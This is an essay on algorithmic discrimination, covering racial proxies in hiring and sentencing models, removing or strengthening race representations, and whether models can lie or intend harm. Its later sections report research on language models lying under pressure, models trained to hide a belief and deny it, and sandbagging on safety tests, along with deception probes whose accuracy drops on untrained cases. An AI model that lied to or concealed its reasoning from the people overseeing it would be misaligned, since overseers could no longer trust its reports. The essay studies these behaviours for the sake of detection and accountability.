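| Prejudice and ill will | Not wrongful discrimination by its current users | Same | Same | Nothing by itself, but ignoring a known penalty could show disregard |
| Due weight in deliberation | Wrong only if its users discount applicants' interests | Same | Same | Nothing by itself |
| Demeaning treatment | Wrong | Probably not wrong | Unclear | Whether the score penalises something with a demeaning public meaning |
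| Deliberative freedom and equal standing | Wrong | Depends on the job and the reasons for the gaps | Probably wrong | Which traits lower the score, and whose assumptions it learned |
| Harm | Wrong if it does enough harm | Same, possibly worse | Same | Nothing by itself, though it helps to predict harm |

Where the inside of a model matters on these accounts, it is mostly because of what the score depends on. Whether the model could misrepresent someone rarely matters, but it does in the case of the White applicant whom A rejects because of his name. Lippert-Rasmussen and Garcia both allow that people can discriminate against someone because they mistakenly believe he belongs to a group. A's treatment of the applicant resembles that kind of mistake only if *r* represents race and not just names.

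Reversing A's penalty to make the score *e* + 2*r* gives a screener more like the language models that favour Black names. It carries the same information about race, but many of the theories' verdicts change. Marking down White names rarely demeans White people, and the harm counts for less if the people who lose out are better off. On Arneson's account, someone who built such a screener on a flattering stereotype could still be discriminating wrongfully. Some American abolitionists imagined that enslaved people were especially noble, and Arneson thinks that acting on such a belief is also wrongful discrimination if the believer formed it carelessly enough.

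### A perfect proxy in criminal sentencing

When judges use a tool that predicts reoffending, a high-risk classification can lead to a harsher sentence. Developers usually leave race out of these tools. Davies and Douglas (2020) argue in *Learning to Discriminate* that leaving it out may achieve little, because a machine-learning tool with enough data could learn a *perfect proxy* for race. They define a perfect proxy as a combination of variables that fully captures the correlation between race and recorded reoffending, so that adding race would not change anyone's risk classification.

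They leave open whether using a perfect proxy is literally direct discrimination. That may depend on whether the concept of race has to figure in the process that leads to the treatment, or whether it is enough that race itself is a cause. They ask instead whether it is as wrong as using race openly:

1. A tool with a perfect proxy and a tool that uses race openly put every defendant in the same risk class.
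2. If discrimination is wrong because of who ends up with harsher sentences, using one tool is as wrong as using the other.
3. If discrimination is wrong because of the disrespect it expresses, using the proxy can be as wrong as using race, at least once people know about the proxy and the group has a history of oppression.
4. So on either explanation, withholding race from the tool may do nothing to make its use less wrong.

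Davies and Douglas support the third premise with a story about two towns. The people of Springfield hate the people of Shelbyville without having met them. Then a traveller discovers that everyone in Springfield is White and everyone in Shelbyville is Black, because racism drove Black families out of Springfield generations ago. The news spreads, and the hatred continues. Saying "I want nothing to do with anyone from Shelbyville" now expresses racial disrespect, even if the speaker hasn't heard the news.

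Davies and Douglas argue that machine-learning tools would have a social meaning despite being new, because racial profiling and risk assessment are already familiar and their meaning would carry over. A harder objection to answer is that the Springfielders *hate* their neighbours, while a court that uses a risk tool need not hate anyone. The story may show only that hatred becomes racist when people know that its targets all belong to one race. Davies and Douglas partly allow for this by limiting their claim to cases in which nobody tries to reduce the tool's racial effects and members of the group can reasonably see its use as indifference to past injustice.

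The definition of a perfect proxy causes more trouble, because a feature can meet it and still predict race poorly. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants grew up in poverty, and that 50% of those who grew up poor reoffend, compared with 20% of everyone else, regardless of race. Black defendants then reoffend more often, at 38% against 32%, and childhood poverty accounts for the entire difference. Adding race to a model that already uses poverty would not change its predictions, so poverty meets the definition of a perfect proxy. Yet with equal numbers of Black and White defendants, someone guessing race from poverty would be right only 60% of the time.

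This is much closer to a variant of the Springfield and Shelbyville example than to the original. In the variant, Springfield is only 55% White and Shelbyville only 55% Black, and Davies and Douglas themselves find a racist meaning less clear. The first premise remains true, but only because a tool that had data on race would ignore that data, as B does. The argument about disrespect therefore needs a proxy that also picks out nearly all the members of a group and few other people.

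At 95%, C comes close to doing that, but its quantity may not be a perfect proxy. If C imitates managers who judged applicants by race, the proxy is imperfect, because adding race would correct C's errors about the other 5%. If C favours colleges whose graduates really do better in both groups, and race adds nothing to the prediction, the proxy is perfect. The definition therefore gives the more alarming label, "perfect proxy", to the more innocent version of C.

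Even a rule that picks out a group exactly might not count as discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen imagines a world in which men never live past 70 and women always live to at least 1,000. A hospital that gives scarce treatment to whoever has had fewer years of life will always save a man before a woman, but it doesn't discriminate by sex, because the doctors attach no significance to sex in itself.

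### When no decision depends on the representation

Since B never uses *r*, it encodes race without representing it. But suppose B had a second output that used *r* to guess each applicant's race, and that nobody read the guesses. B would then represent race, and could get it wrong, without this affecting anyone's chances of an interview. It isn't obvious that an applicant would have anything to complain about.

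The philosopher Rima Basu argues that people can wrong each other by what they believe, apart from anything they do as a result. In an example from Basu and Mark Schroeder, a recovering alcoholic comes home sober from a reception where another guest spilled wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it and concludes he has been drinking. He might reasonably feel that she owes him an apology, even though she had evidence and hasn't said a word. Basu thinks racist beliefs can wrong people in the same way. A waiter who expects a Black diner to tip badly because of statistics about Black diners may wrong that diner, even if the service is good.

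Even if Basu is right about people, the argument doesn't carry over easily to B. On this view, the content of the belief is what matters, and the belief that someone is Black is not an insult. A lower estimate of a person's competence because of her race would more plausibly be one. Fuentes and Mueller looked for something like that in language models and found no significant racial differences in hiring.

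The more basic objection is that a component of B can represent race without B believing anything. The alcoholic's complaint also depends on what his wife owes him, and B can't owe anyone trust or the benefit of the doubt. Someone who thinks a more sophisticated AI system has beliefs would still need to argue that it has such obligations.

### Inferring what someone has not disclosed

An applicant can object to the unread guess without claiming that B believes it. She could object on grounds of privacy that a company has worked out something about her that she chose not to tell it. She could make this objection even if the guess had got her an interview.

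It is weak when a network infers race from a name that the applicant supplied, since most readers of her résumé would make the same inference. It is stronger when people have reason to hide the trait. For example, a network might infer a disability from a gap in employment, or that someone is gay from the clubs he lists. As Lippert-Rasmussen notes, gay people in a homophobic society often have a strong incentive to conceal their sexuality.

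How serious the complaint is depends on what privacy involves. If privacy is control over information about oneself, the applicant loses some of it as soon as the company generates and stores the guess. If she loses privacy only when somebody learns the information, an unread guess only puts her privacy at risk. The original version of B, without the second output, creates less risk, because someone would have to keep its activations and train a probe on them. Anyone with her résumé could try to make the same inference from it. Her complaint therefore depends more on what the company stores, and who can access it, than on how accurately a probe could predict the trait.

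A probe that auditors train to find out whether a screening model encodes disability could also help the employer identify disabled applicants. An applicant might reasonably accept an auditor using the probe and then deleting it, but still object to the employer keeping a copy.

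## Whether to remove a model's representation of race or strengthen it

A developer who finds that a screener represents race could try to remove the representation. Without *r*, screener A couldn't penalise applicants for their race, because a model can't act on what it doesn't represent. But removing the representation would also prevent a model from correcting for race. If Black applicants in B's pool have shorter employment records partly because earlier employers turned them away, B could allow for this only by taking race into account. That is a reason to keep a model's representation of race, or even to strengthen it.

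### Blindness and awareness

Both ideas are older than today's language models. The first is known as *fairness through unawareness* and originally meant leaving protected attributes out of a model's inputs. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) notes that critics liken it to racial colour-blindness, which they regard as a racist ideology. A more technical objection is that other data can reveal the missing attribute. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called such data "redundant encodings", and screener C's mixture is an example. Erasure goes further than unawareness because it removes race from the activations, wherever it came from.

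By "awareness", Dwork and colleagues meant knowing how similar two people are for the purposes of a particular decision. They assume that someone can supply a distance *d*(*x*, *y*), between 0 and 1, for any two applicants. If *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible outcomes for *x*, a fair model must satisfy

D(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of an interview can differ by at most 10 percentage points. Race doesn't appear in the formula, but people may need it to work out the distances. Dwork and colleagues mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. In the same way, an employer might decide that five unbroken years of work by a Black applicant are equivalent to six by a White one. Someone has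 to justify that judgement, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the distances is among the hardest parts of their proposal.

### An experiment with "black" and "white"

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models can become more biased by failing to represent race. It adapts a word test from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Bai and colleagues based the test on a psychological one that measures how quickly people pair words. In one of their examples, GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" next to each of 16 words. It put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, although it had shown little bias on standard benchmarks.

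Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 implicit and explicit prompts and gave them to a base version and an aligned (post-trained) version of Meta's Llama 3 70B. In an implicit prompt, they might list "walkman" and "grenade" and tell the model to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. In the matching explicit prompt, they asked the model how much it agreed that black is more related to one of them and white to the other. Other prompts used pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or words for guilt and innocence.

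| Type of prompt | Base model | Aligned model | Unbiased score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees that black goes with the negative word | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: pairs black with the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. When the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave the negative word to the Black name only 38.5% of the time. When instructed to consider black and white purely as colours, it paired black with the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without that instruction. This suggests that the aligned model was already treating the words as colours.

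Alignment may have caused part of the increase just by making the model better at the task, which could have turned a weak association into a consistent one. Base models are poor at following instructions, and one that answered at random would score about 50% on both kinds of prompt. Wang, Shen and Thaler similarly found that post-training increased the effect of every trait and qualification in hiring.

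### The race-blind score

For most of their internal tests, Sun and colleagues switched to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They took the activation for "black" or "white" from an implicit prompt and patched it into a question that asked whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. They then calculated a race-blind score:

race-blind score = Δ*P*(colour) − Δ*P*(race)

Δ*P* is the change in an answer's probability caused by patching, averaged over the layers from which the activation was taken. If patching raises the probability of "colour" from 40% to 55% and lowers that of "race" from 40% to 36%, the score is 0.15 − (−0.04) = 0.19. A positive score means the activation shifts the model towards "colour", and a negative score means it shifts the model towards "race".

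| Words in the implicit prompt | Aligned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same, described as colours | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names associated with Black or White people | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model's activations for "black" and "white" had almost the same effect whether or not the prompt described the words as colours. Sun and colleagues conclude that it represented them mainly as colours, while the base model's representation remained ambiguous between colour and race. The conclusion about the base model is less secure. Its score hardly changed even for names like DeShawn, which are not colour words, so the test may not work well on that model.

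They also had the 70B model describe its own activations for the two words in plain language. On implicit prompts, the aligned version produced 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base version. This is their only internal evidence from the 70B model, where they had measured how alignment affected behaviour. The aligned 8B model was a less suitable subject because it gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it had never appeared unbiased.

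### Making the model more aware of race

Next, Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the aligned 8B model while it answered implicit prompts. The share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The intervention worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous use of "black" and "white" led to a statement about race. This cut biased pairings to 42.4%. Biased answers to explicit prompts also fell, from 61.1% to between 0.5% and 15.1%, depending on which layers they trained. But the model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time when they trained the late layers or all layers, compared with 3.7% when they trained only the early layers.

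These experiments show that pushing the model towards the racial meaning changes its answers. Sun and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because representing race triggers safeguards that an aligned model learned in post-training. They did not locate any safeguard or test what happens when one is blocked. A useful check would be to put the same activations into the base model, which has no such safeguards. If its bias fell just as much, the explanation would have to be something else.

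Other explanations are possible. If the new activations merely disrupted the model, its answers would also move towards 50%, and the researchers report no comparison with unrelated activations. The fine-tuning examples taught more than the meaning of two words. One example answer described White and Black employees experiencing workplace policies differently because of "corporate bias", and a model trained on such sentences might avoid stereotypes because it has learned to talk about discrimination.

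### Whether an association with a colour can be racial

The word test doesn't involve any Black or White people, so if the aligned model represents "black" only as a colour, it isn't obvious that pairing the word with "guilty" is a racial bias.

If a bias is racial because of what the model represents, then this pairing isn't a racial bias. It would be more like associating black with mourning. In the version of the test with names, which was clearly about race, the aligned model gave the negative word to the White name more often. On this view, the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% would mean only that alignment had changed how the model understood the question. This answer assumes that the colour meaning had displaced the racial one, and a score of 0.188 in a smaller model is not enough to establish that.

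On a historical account, the origin of the association matters. English has phrases such as "black mark" and "black mood", and many guns are black, which might be enough to explain the pairing with "revolver". The pairing with "guilty" could instead come from text that portrays Black people as criminals. If so, the association might count as racial on an account like Johnson's even though the model now treats the word as a colour, just as a postcode can be a proxy for race because of old lending maps. Researchers could test this by training a model on text without racial uses of the two words and checking whether the pairings remain. Sun and colleagues leave the origins of the association to future work.

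Sun and colleagues count the association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, whatever the speaker claims to have meant. This is a reasonable standard for text that people will read, since "black" next to "guilty" can insult a reader regardless of the activations behind it. But we can't use it to determine whether the model would treat a Black defendant or job applicant worse.

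Bai and colleagues tested whether such associations predict decisions. They had GPT-4 complete a word test and then make a related choice, such as deciding which of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, should draw something "painful" and which should draw something "joyful". The odds of a choice that disadvantaged the marginalised group were about 2.7 times higher with the strongest possible association than with none. However, the choices closely mirrored the word tests, and GPT-4 did both in a single prompt, so it may have been repeating its earlier answers.

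Looking at what the model represents seems the right way to tell whether it was judging people by race, and by that test the aligned Llama probably wasn't. Its developer could still have good reason to change the answers because of how readers will understand them.

### Whether cleaner representations give fairer outcomes

Researchers call bias in a model's representations or basic word predictions *intrinsic*, and bias that appears when someone uses the model for a task *extrinsic*. Early studies found only a weak connection between the two. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained versions of RoBERTa, an older language model, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They altered the training data in several ways to reduce gender bias,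 then compared two measures of intrinsic bias with the extrinsic bias that remained.

In the pronoun task, how easily a probe could extract gender explained 82% of the variation in the gap between the model's performance on stereotypical sentences and on others. A measure of association, such as whether women's names are closer to words about family than to words about careers, explained only 25%. In the occupation task, both measures explained less than 5% of the variation in how closely the model's errors followed gender stereotypes, although the probe results predicted some other measures of bias better.

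The internal measures were also useful because the bias in a model's decisions can fall without much change to its internal representations. One version of the occupation model learned from equal numbers of men and women in each job. The correlation between its gender gap in an occupation and the share of women in that occupation was 0.32, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model, but a probe could still extract gender from its representations. When Orgad and colleagues froze the rest of the network and retrained only the last layer on the original data, the correlation went back up to 0.70.

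Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argued that we should not expect a model with weaker biased associations to perform more equally across groups. They imagined a country where people from the south use "northern" as an insult and people from the north never use the word. Removing the negative association from "northern" would do nothing for northerners who use the model, and it would make the model worse at understanding southerners. When they tested 13 models, they found no sign that those with weaker gender associations performed more equally for men and women. Their three measures of association also often gave conflicting results.

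Cabello and colleagues used "fairness" to mean that a model works equally well for different groups of users, so their result doesn't directly concern the people a model assesses. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (2022) compared a range of debiasing methods and also concluded that representational fairness does not imply empirical fairness.

More recent work finds a stronger link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias in some settings. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) suggest that earlier studies missed this link because they fine-tuned older kinds of model and measured the two biases in different ways. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues used the same measure for both. For each of 40 occupations, they recorded how much a male or female pronoun changed the model's choice of whom a sentence was about, first from its raw word predictions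 and then when it answered a prompt. The correlation between the two results was at least 0.94 in all four models they tested.

This correlation is evidence that biases persist after prompting, but both measurements are of outputs, so it doesn't show that activations predict behaviour. The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation is high. In Llama 3 70B, a simple prompt reduced the average bias from 22% to 10%, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same.

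Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested the connection by changing the intrinsic bias. They used questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and trained three models to make the two about equally likely. The most important part of the training penalised the squared difference between the two probabilities:

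(*p*(stereotypical answer) − *p*(other answer))²

In Llama-3.1 8B, the average gap between the two answers fell from 0.560 to 0.059. When training only suppressed the stereotypical answer and encouraged the other one, without this penalty, Gemma-2 2B overcorrected and gave the opposite answer every time.

Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to predict people's employment, income and credit risk. Disparities between men and women shrank in 23 of 27 comparisons, but usually not by much. The treatment shrank the Llama model's internal gap by almost 90%, but the difference between how often it predicted high incomes for men and for women fell only from 30.8 percentage points to 30.3. The model probably learned this difference from the income data, in which more men than women have high incomes.

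*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes from the wider research that measures of intrinsic bias are not enough to predict how a model will behave. Behaviour is not easy to measure either. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audits of the outputs of ten leading models and found that the audits disagreed about which models were the most biased. Some of the weak correlations between intrinsic bias and behaviour may therefore come from problems with the measures of behaviour, as well as with the measures of intrinsic bias.

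### When each remedy helps

Removing race makes most sense when race should have no bearing on the decision and researchers can isolate the part of the network that uses it. Screener A meets both conditions, and the language models whose interview gaps Karvonen and Marks reduced with affine editing roughly met them too. Strengthening A's representation of race would make things worse, because a more accurate *r* would also penalize the Black applicants whose names had previously spared them. Strengthening the representation helps only if the model uses the information better than A does.

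This is also why Sun and colleagues' remedy may not work for hiring. The aligned Llama seemed not to detect that a question might be about race, but the models in Karvonen and Marks's study clearly responded to race and favoured Black applicants.

If other developers will build on a model, its developer would have to change the representation itself as well as correct the final decisions. Orgad and colleagues' occupation model lost most of its improvement when someone retrained one layer. The developer would still need to test each new use, because Arzaghi and colleagues' income model acquired a large gap from its new data.

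Some tasks can't be done well without awareness of group differences. If a clothing shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads, US law may require an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, which presents 16,000 questions. Half call for treating groups differently and half for treating them the same. They found that 32 of 37 existing fairness benchmarks reward models for ignoring group differences.

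They score models on two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for different treatment that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model wrongly treated groups differently. A model that correctly answered all 8,000 questions calling for different treatment, but also treated groups differently in the 8,000 that called for equal treatment, would score 1 for difference awareness and 0.5 for contextual awareness.

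Prompts that told models to be unbiased nearly always lowered their difference awareness. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to treat groups differently where they shouldn't. Wang, Phan and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can tell a model when a difference matters.

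Removing *r* from screener B wouldn't change its scores, because they don't depend on *r*. If the employer has evidence that a short employment record is a worse guide to ability for applicants who have faced discrimination, B would need information about race to adjust for that, assuming the law allows it. Neither remedy helps much with screener C, because removing the information about race would leave nothing to score applicants by, and making the quantity a better guide to race wouldn't make it a better guide to who can do the job. The employer would do better to replace that quantity with something more closely related to the work.

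An employer can also keep race out of the model that makes the decisions and use data on race only to check the results. Dwork and colleagues point out that people can test a classifier's fairness with data that the classifier never receives.

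## Who is responsible, and for what kind of act

Suppose a language model screens résumés and writes the rejection letters. One letter says that race played no part in the decision, although the same résumé with a White name would have got an interview. The letter contains an error if the model represents that sentence as true, and may contain a lie if the model represents it as false. The model might also represent it as neither, and write it only because rejection letters often include such a sentence. The applicant loses the interview in every case, but she could reasonably think a lie worse than a mistake.

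### When a representation counts as a belief

A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so a model can lie only if it has something like beliefs. Some sceptics say it can't have them, because language models only predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reply in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this confuses the goal of training with how a system reaches it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, yet we form accurate beliefs about many things. A model might likewise mark sentences internally as true or false because doing so helps it predict what comes next.

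They set four requirements for calling such a mark belief-like, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that a probe's readings of the mark should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer. Coherence means that a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark its negation as false, and should mark a rephrased version of the sentence the same way as the original. Uniformity means that one way of decoding the mark should work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the traits that predict job performance. Use, like Harding's condition of the same name, means that the mark must help determine what the model writes.

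None of these is enough alone. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had identified true statements with high accuracy. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in lie detectors, which can confuse lying with negation. Coherence is also too easy to satisfy, since a mark for "most Westerners believe this" could be as coherent as a mark for truth.

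Screener A falls well short of these standards. Its number *r* can be wrong about an applicant, but A can't lie, because it has no sentences to negate or rephrase. A language model comes closer, but its beliefs about why it rejected someone are harder to test than its beliefs about Paris. Researchers would first need to find the true reason, which they could do only by changing the application or the activations and running the model again.

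### Contradicting a belief under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures lying without looking inside models. It treats a model's belief as whatever the model consistently answers when nothing gives it a reason to lie. Each of the 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a prompt that pressures the model to say something false about it. The researchers also ask the model about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. Another language model then extracts the answers. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie. The benchmark measures the belief's accuracy separately, so a model that sincerely repeats a mistake is inaccurate but honest.

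The researchers tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. The ten models whose rates they list lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated verdict 86.4% of the time. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its previous answer had been true, its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

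Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and aims to make someone else believe it. They measured only the contradiction. They wrote the aim into the examples and didn't check whether the models had it. In some examples, the aim belongs more obviously to someone else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one category in which the instructions privately give the model facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. A company that gave a hiring model such instructions would be lying to applicants whether or not the model believed anything.

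### Probes for deception

A model that had learned to deny something in every setting would look honest on MASK, because its denial would count as its belief. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of lying in models' activations. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instructed Llama 3.3 70B either to be honest or to deceive, then ran it on simple statements of fact. They trained linear probes to distinguish the activations produced under the two instructions. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they then tested the probes on other kinds of deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety tests.

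A probe set to flag 1% of honest replies was reported to catch at least 96% of deceptive ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Even at the corrected rate, most of the replies the probe flags will be honest when lies are rare. If 100 of a model's 10,000 replies were lies, the probe would flag about 73 of them and 99 of the 9,900 honest replies.

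Probes like this also transfer better to some tests than to others. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained one on role-played deception in a smaller Llama model. The probe's AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading test, 0.71 on another and 0.61 on deliberate underperformance.

Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubted that some of the models in earlier tests had been lying. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex. So they trained 13 models that reveal a hidden belief or aim in their written reasoning and deny it in their replies. One kind assumes that every user is female. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is a woman and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user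 asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender. A hiring model that used an applicant's race and denied doing so would behave in much the same way.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
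|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC on the trained lies was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but its threshold was in the wrong place. A language model that read the written reasoning did better than any of these detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favored the language model, because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. On lies that followed an instruction, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is some reason to expect progress.

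Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar drop. They trained probes on four language models that had followed instructions to lie. The average AUROC was 0.99 for that kind of lie and 0.67 for kinds absent from the training data. Some probes did no better than chance on one of those kinds, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one. Adding training examples usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting the other kinds, perhaps because the probes became more specialised.

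If a probe flagged the sentence about race in the rejection letter, the employer would have good reason to investigate but couldn't yet conclude that the model had lied.

### Whether a model can intend an outcome

Even a perfect detector of false belief would leave open whether the model meant to mislead anyone. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking what an agent would do if its action made no difference to an outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the idea. An agent that does *a* intends the outcome *o* if some other action *a*′ would be at least as good for it once *o* was certain to happen anyway:

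EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, with *o* guaranteed)

EU is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. In Ward and colleagues' example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, also destroying Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the trouble of setting the fire is worth -20, so the fire is worth 80 overall. If he were sure to get the payment anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, which is more than the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0, which is still less than the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. The full definition also covers people who act for several reasons, by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative as good.

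This refinement corrects a problem in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose a recommendation algorithm's goal is to keep people watching. It would do best if they fell asleep with the app on, but it can't influence whether they do. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the algorithm intends to keep someone watching only when they fall asleep. Under the newer definition, an agent can intend only outcomes it believes it can affect.

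On this test, an engineer who writes A's penalty out of dislike for Black people intends the racial gap, because he wouldn't bother writing it if the gap were certain to exist anyway. An employer who buys A to save time doesn't intend the gap, because he would buy A even if the gap were certain to exist anyway. But Bob still owes Alice something for her car, so the employer may likewise owe rejected applicants something for the gap.

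Researchers can't easily find out what a network values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test for intention. They make an outcome certain to happen anyway and see whether the system changes what it does. A fails this test because its scores would stay the same even if someone else were certain to reject all its Black applicants. GPT-4 sometimes passes. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about taking aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

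The test can also give absurd results. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Changing a prompt, like changing activations, can alter several things at once.

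### Whether there is a fact about a model's goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. If a mouse heads for some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour may fit all three. Examining internal mechanisms may not help, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a mouse might find cheese by searching only for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the networks' weights to a separate classifier, which could not tell which task a network had learned.

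The experiment is weaker than the argument. Its classifier received raw weights rather than the activations researchers normally probe, and networks with very different weights can do the same job. The argument about cheese still applies to A. "Reproduce the managers' decisions", "reduce error" and "give Black applicants fewer interviews" all describe what training pushed A towards, and no measurement is likely to single one out as A's real goal, but someone could still measure the two-point penalty exactly.

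If a future hiring model clearly had beliefs and intentions, we would have reason to call some of its statements lies, but it wouldn't follow that the model was to blame for them. Blaming someone usually assumes that they can appreciate why what they did was wrong. This is close to what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, and none of these tests measures that ability. A model also has no means of compensating an applicant.

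In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin avoid the question of whether machines have minds. They compare an AI program to an agent that acts on people's behalf without intentions, and would hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Liability sometimes depends on what a person actually had in mind, to protect human freedom, for example so that fear of punishment doesn't stop people from speaking, but Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no such freedom to protect. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If an employer would be responsible for a manager who marked down Black applicants, the employer should therefore be responsible for A as well. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay are more willing to treat an AI system's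 conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, but they too see no need to make the system a legal person.

### The responsibility gap

Holding people to reasonable care raises the question of what they could have known. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. For an ordinary machine, the operator is responsible when it works as the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. Machines that learn don't fit this division. In one of Matthias's examples, an executive misses a meeting because a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves them stranded for half an hour. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted what it would learn. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be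 held responsible.

The argument relies partly on the claim that we cannot inspect the information stored in a neural network or see what is missing from it. The first part is out of date, because researchers can now read many traits from a network's activations and test whether its output depends on them. Showing that a trait is absent is still harder, because a failed probe is weak evidence of absence. The three screeners' weights, unlike the lift's, don't change after training, so a developer can examine exactly the network that an employer will use.

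The responsibility gap is also smaller for A. It learned its penalty from the decisions of managers who marked Black applicants down. Those managers are responsible for their own discrimination, and the company that supplied their decisions as training data should have considered what they contained. The danger in such cases may be that too many people share the responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents could become so diffuse that it loses its force.

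### A duty to look inside

The possibility of examining a network suggests an argument that its developer can't always plead ignorance:

1. A developer who didn't know about a racial penalty is excused from blame only if the ignorance was not itself blameworthy.
2. The ignorance was blameworthy if a reasonable check was available and the developer skipped it.
3. Probes and interventions are becoming reasonable checks.
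4. So developers who skip them are losing the excuse of ignorance.

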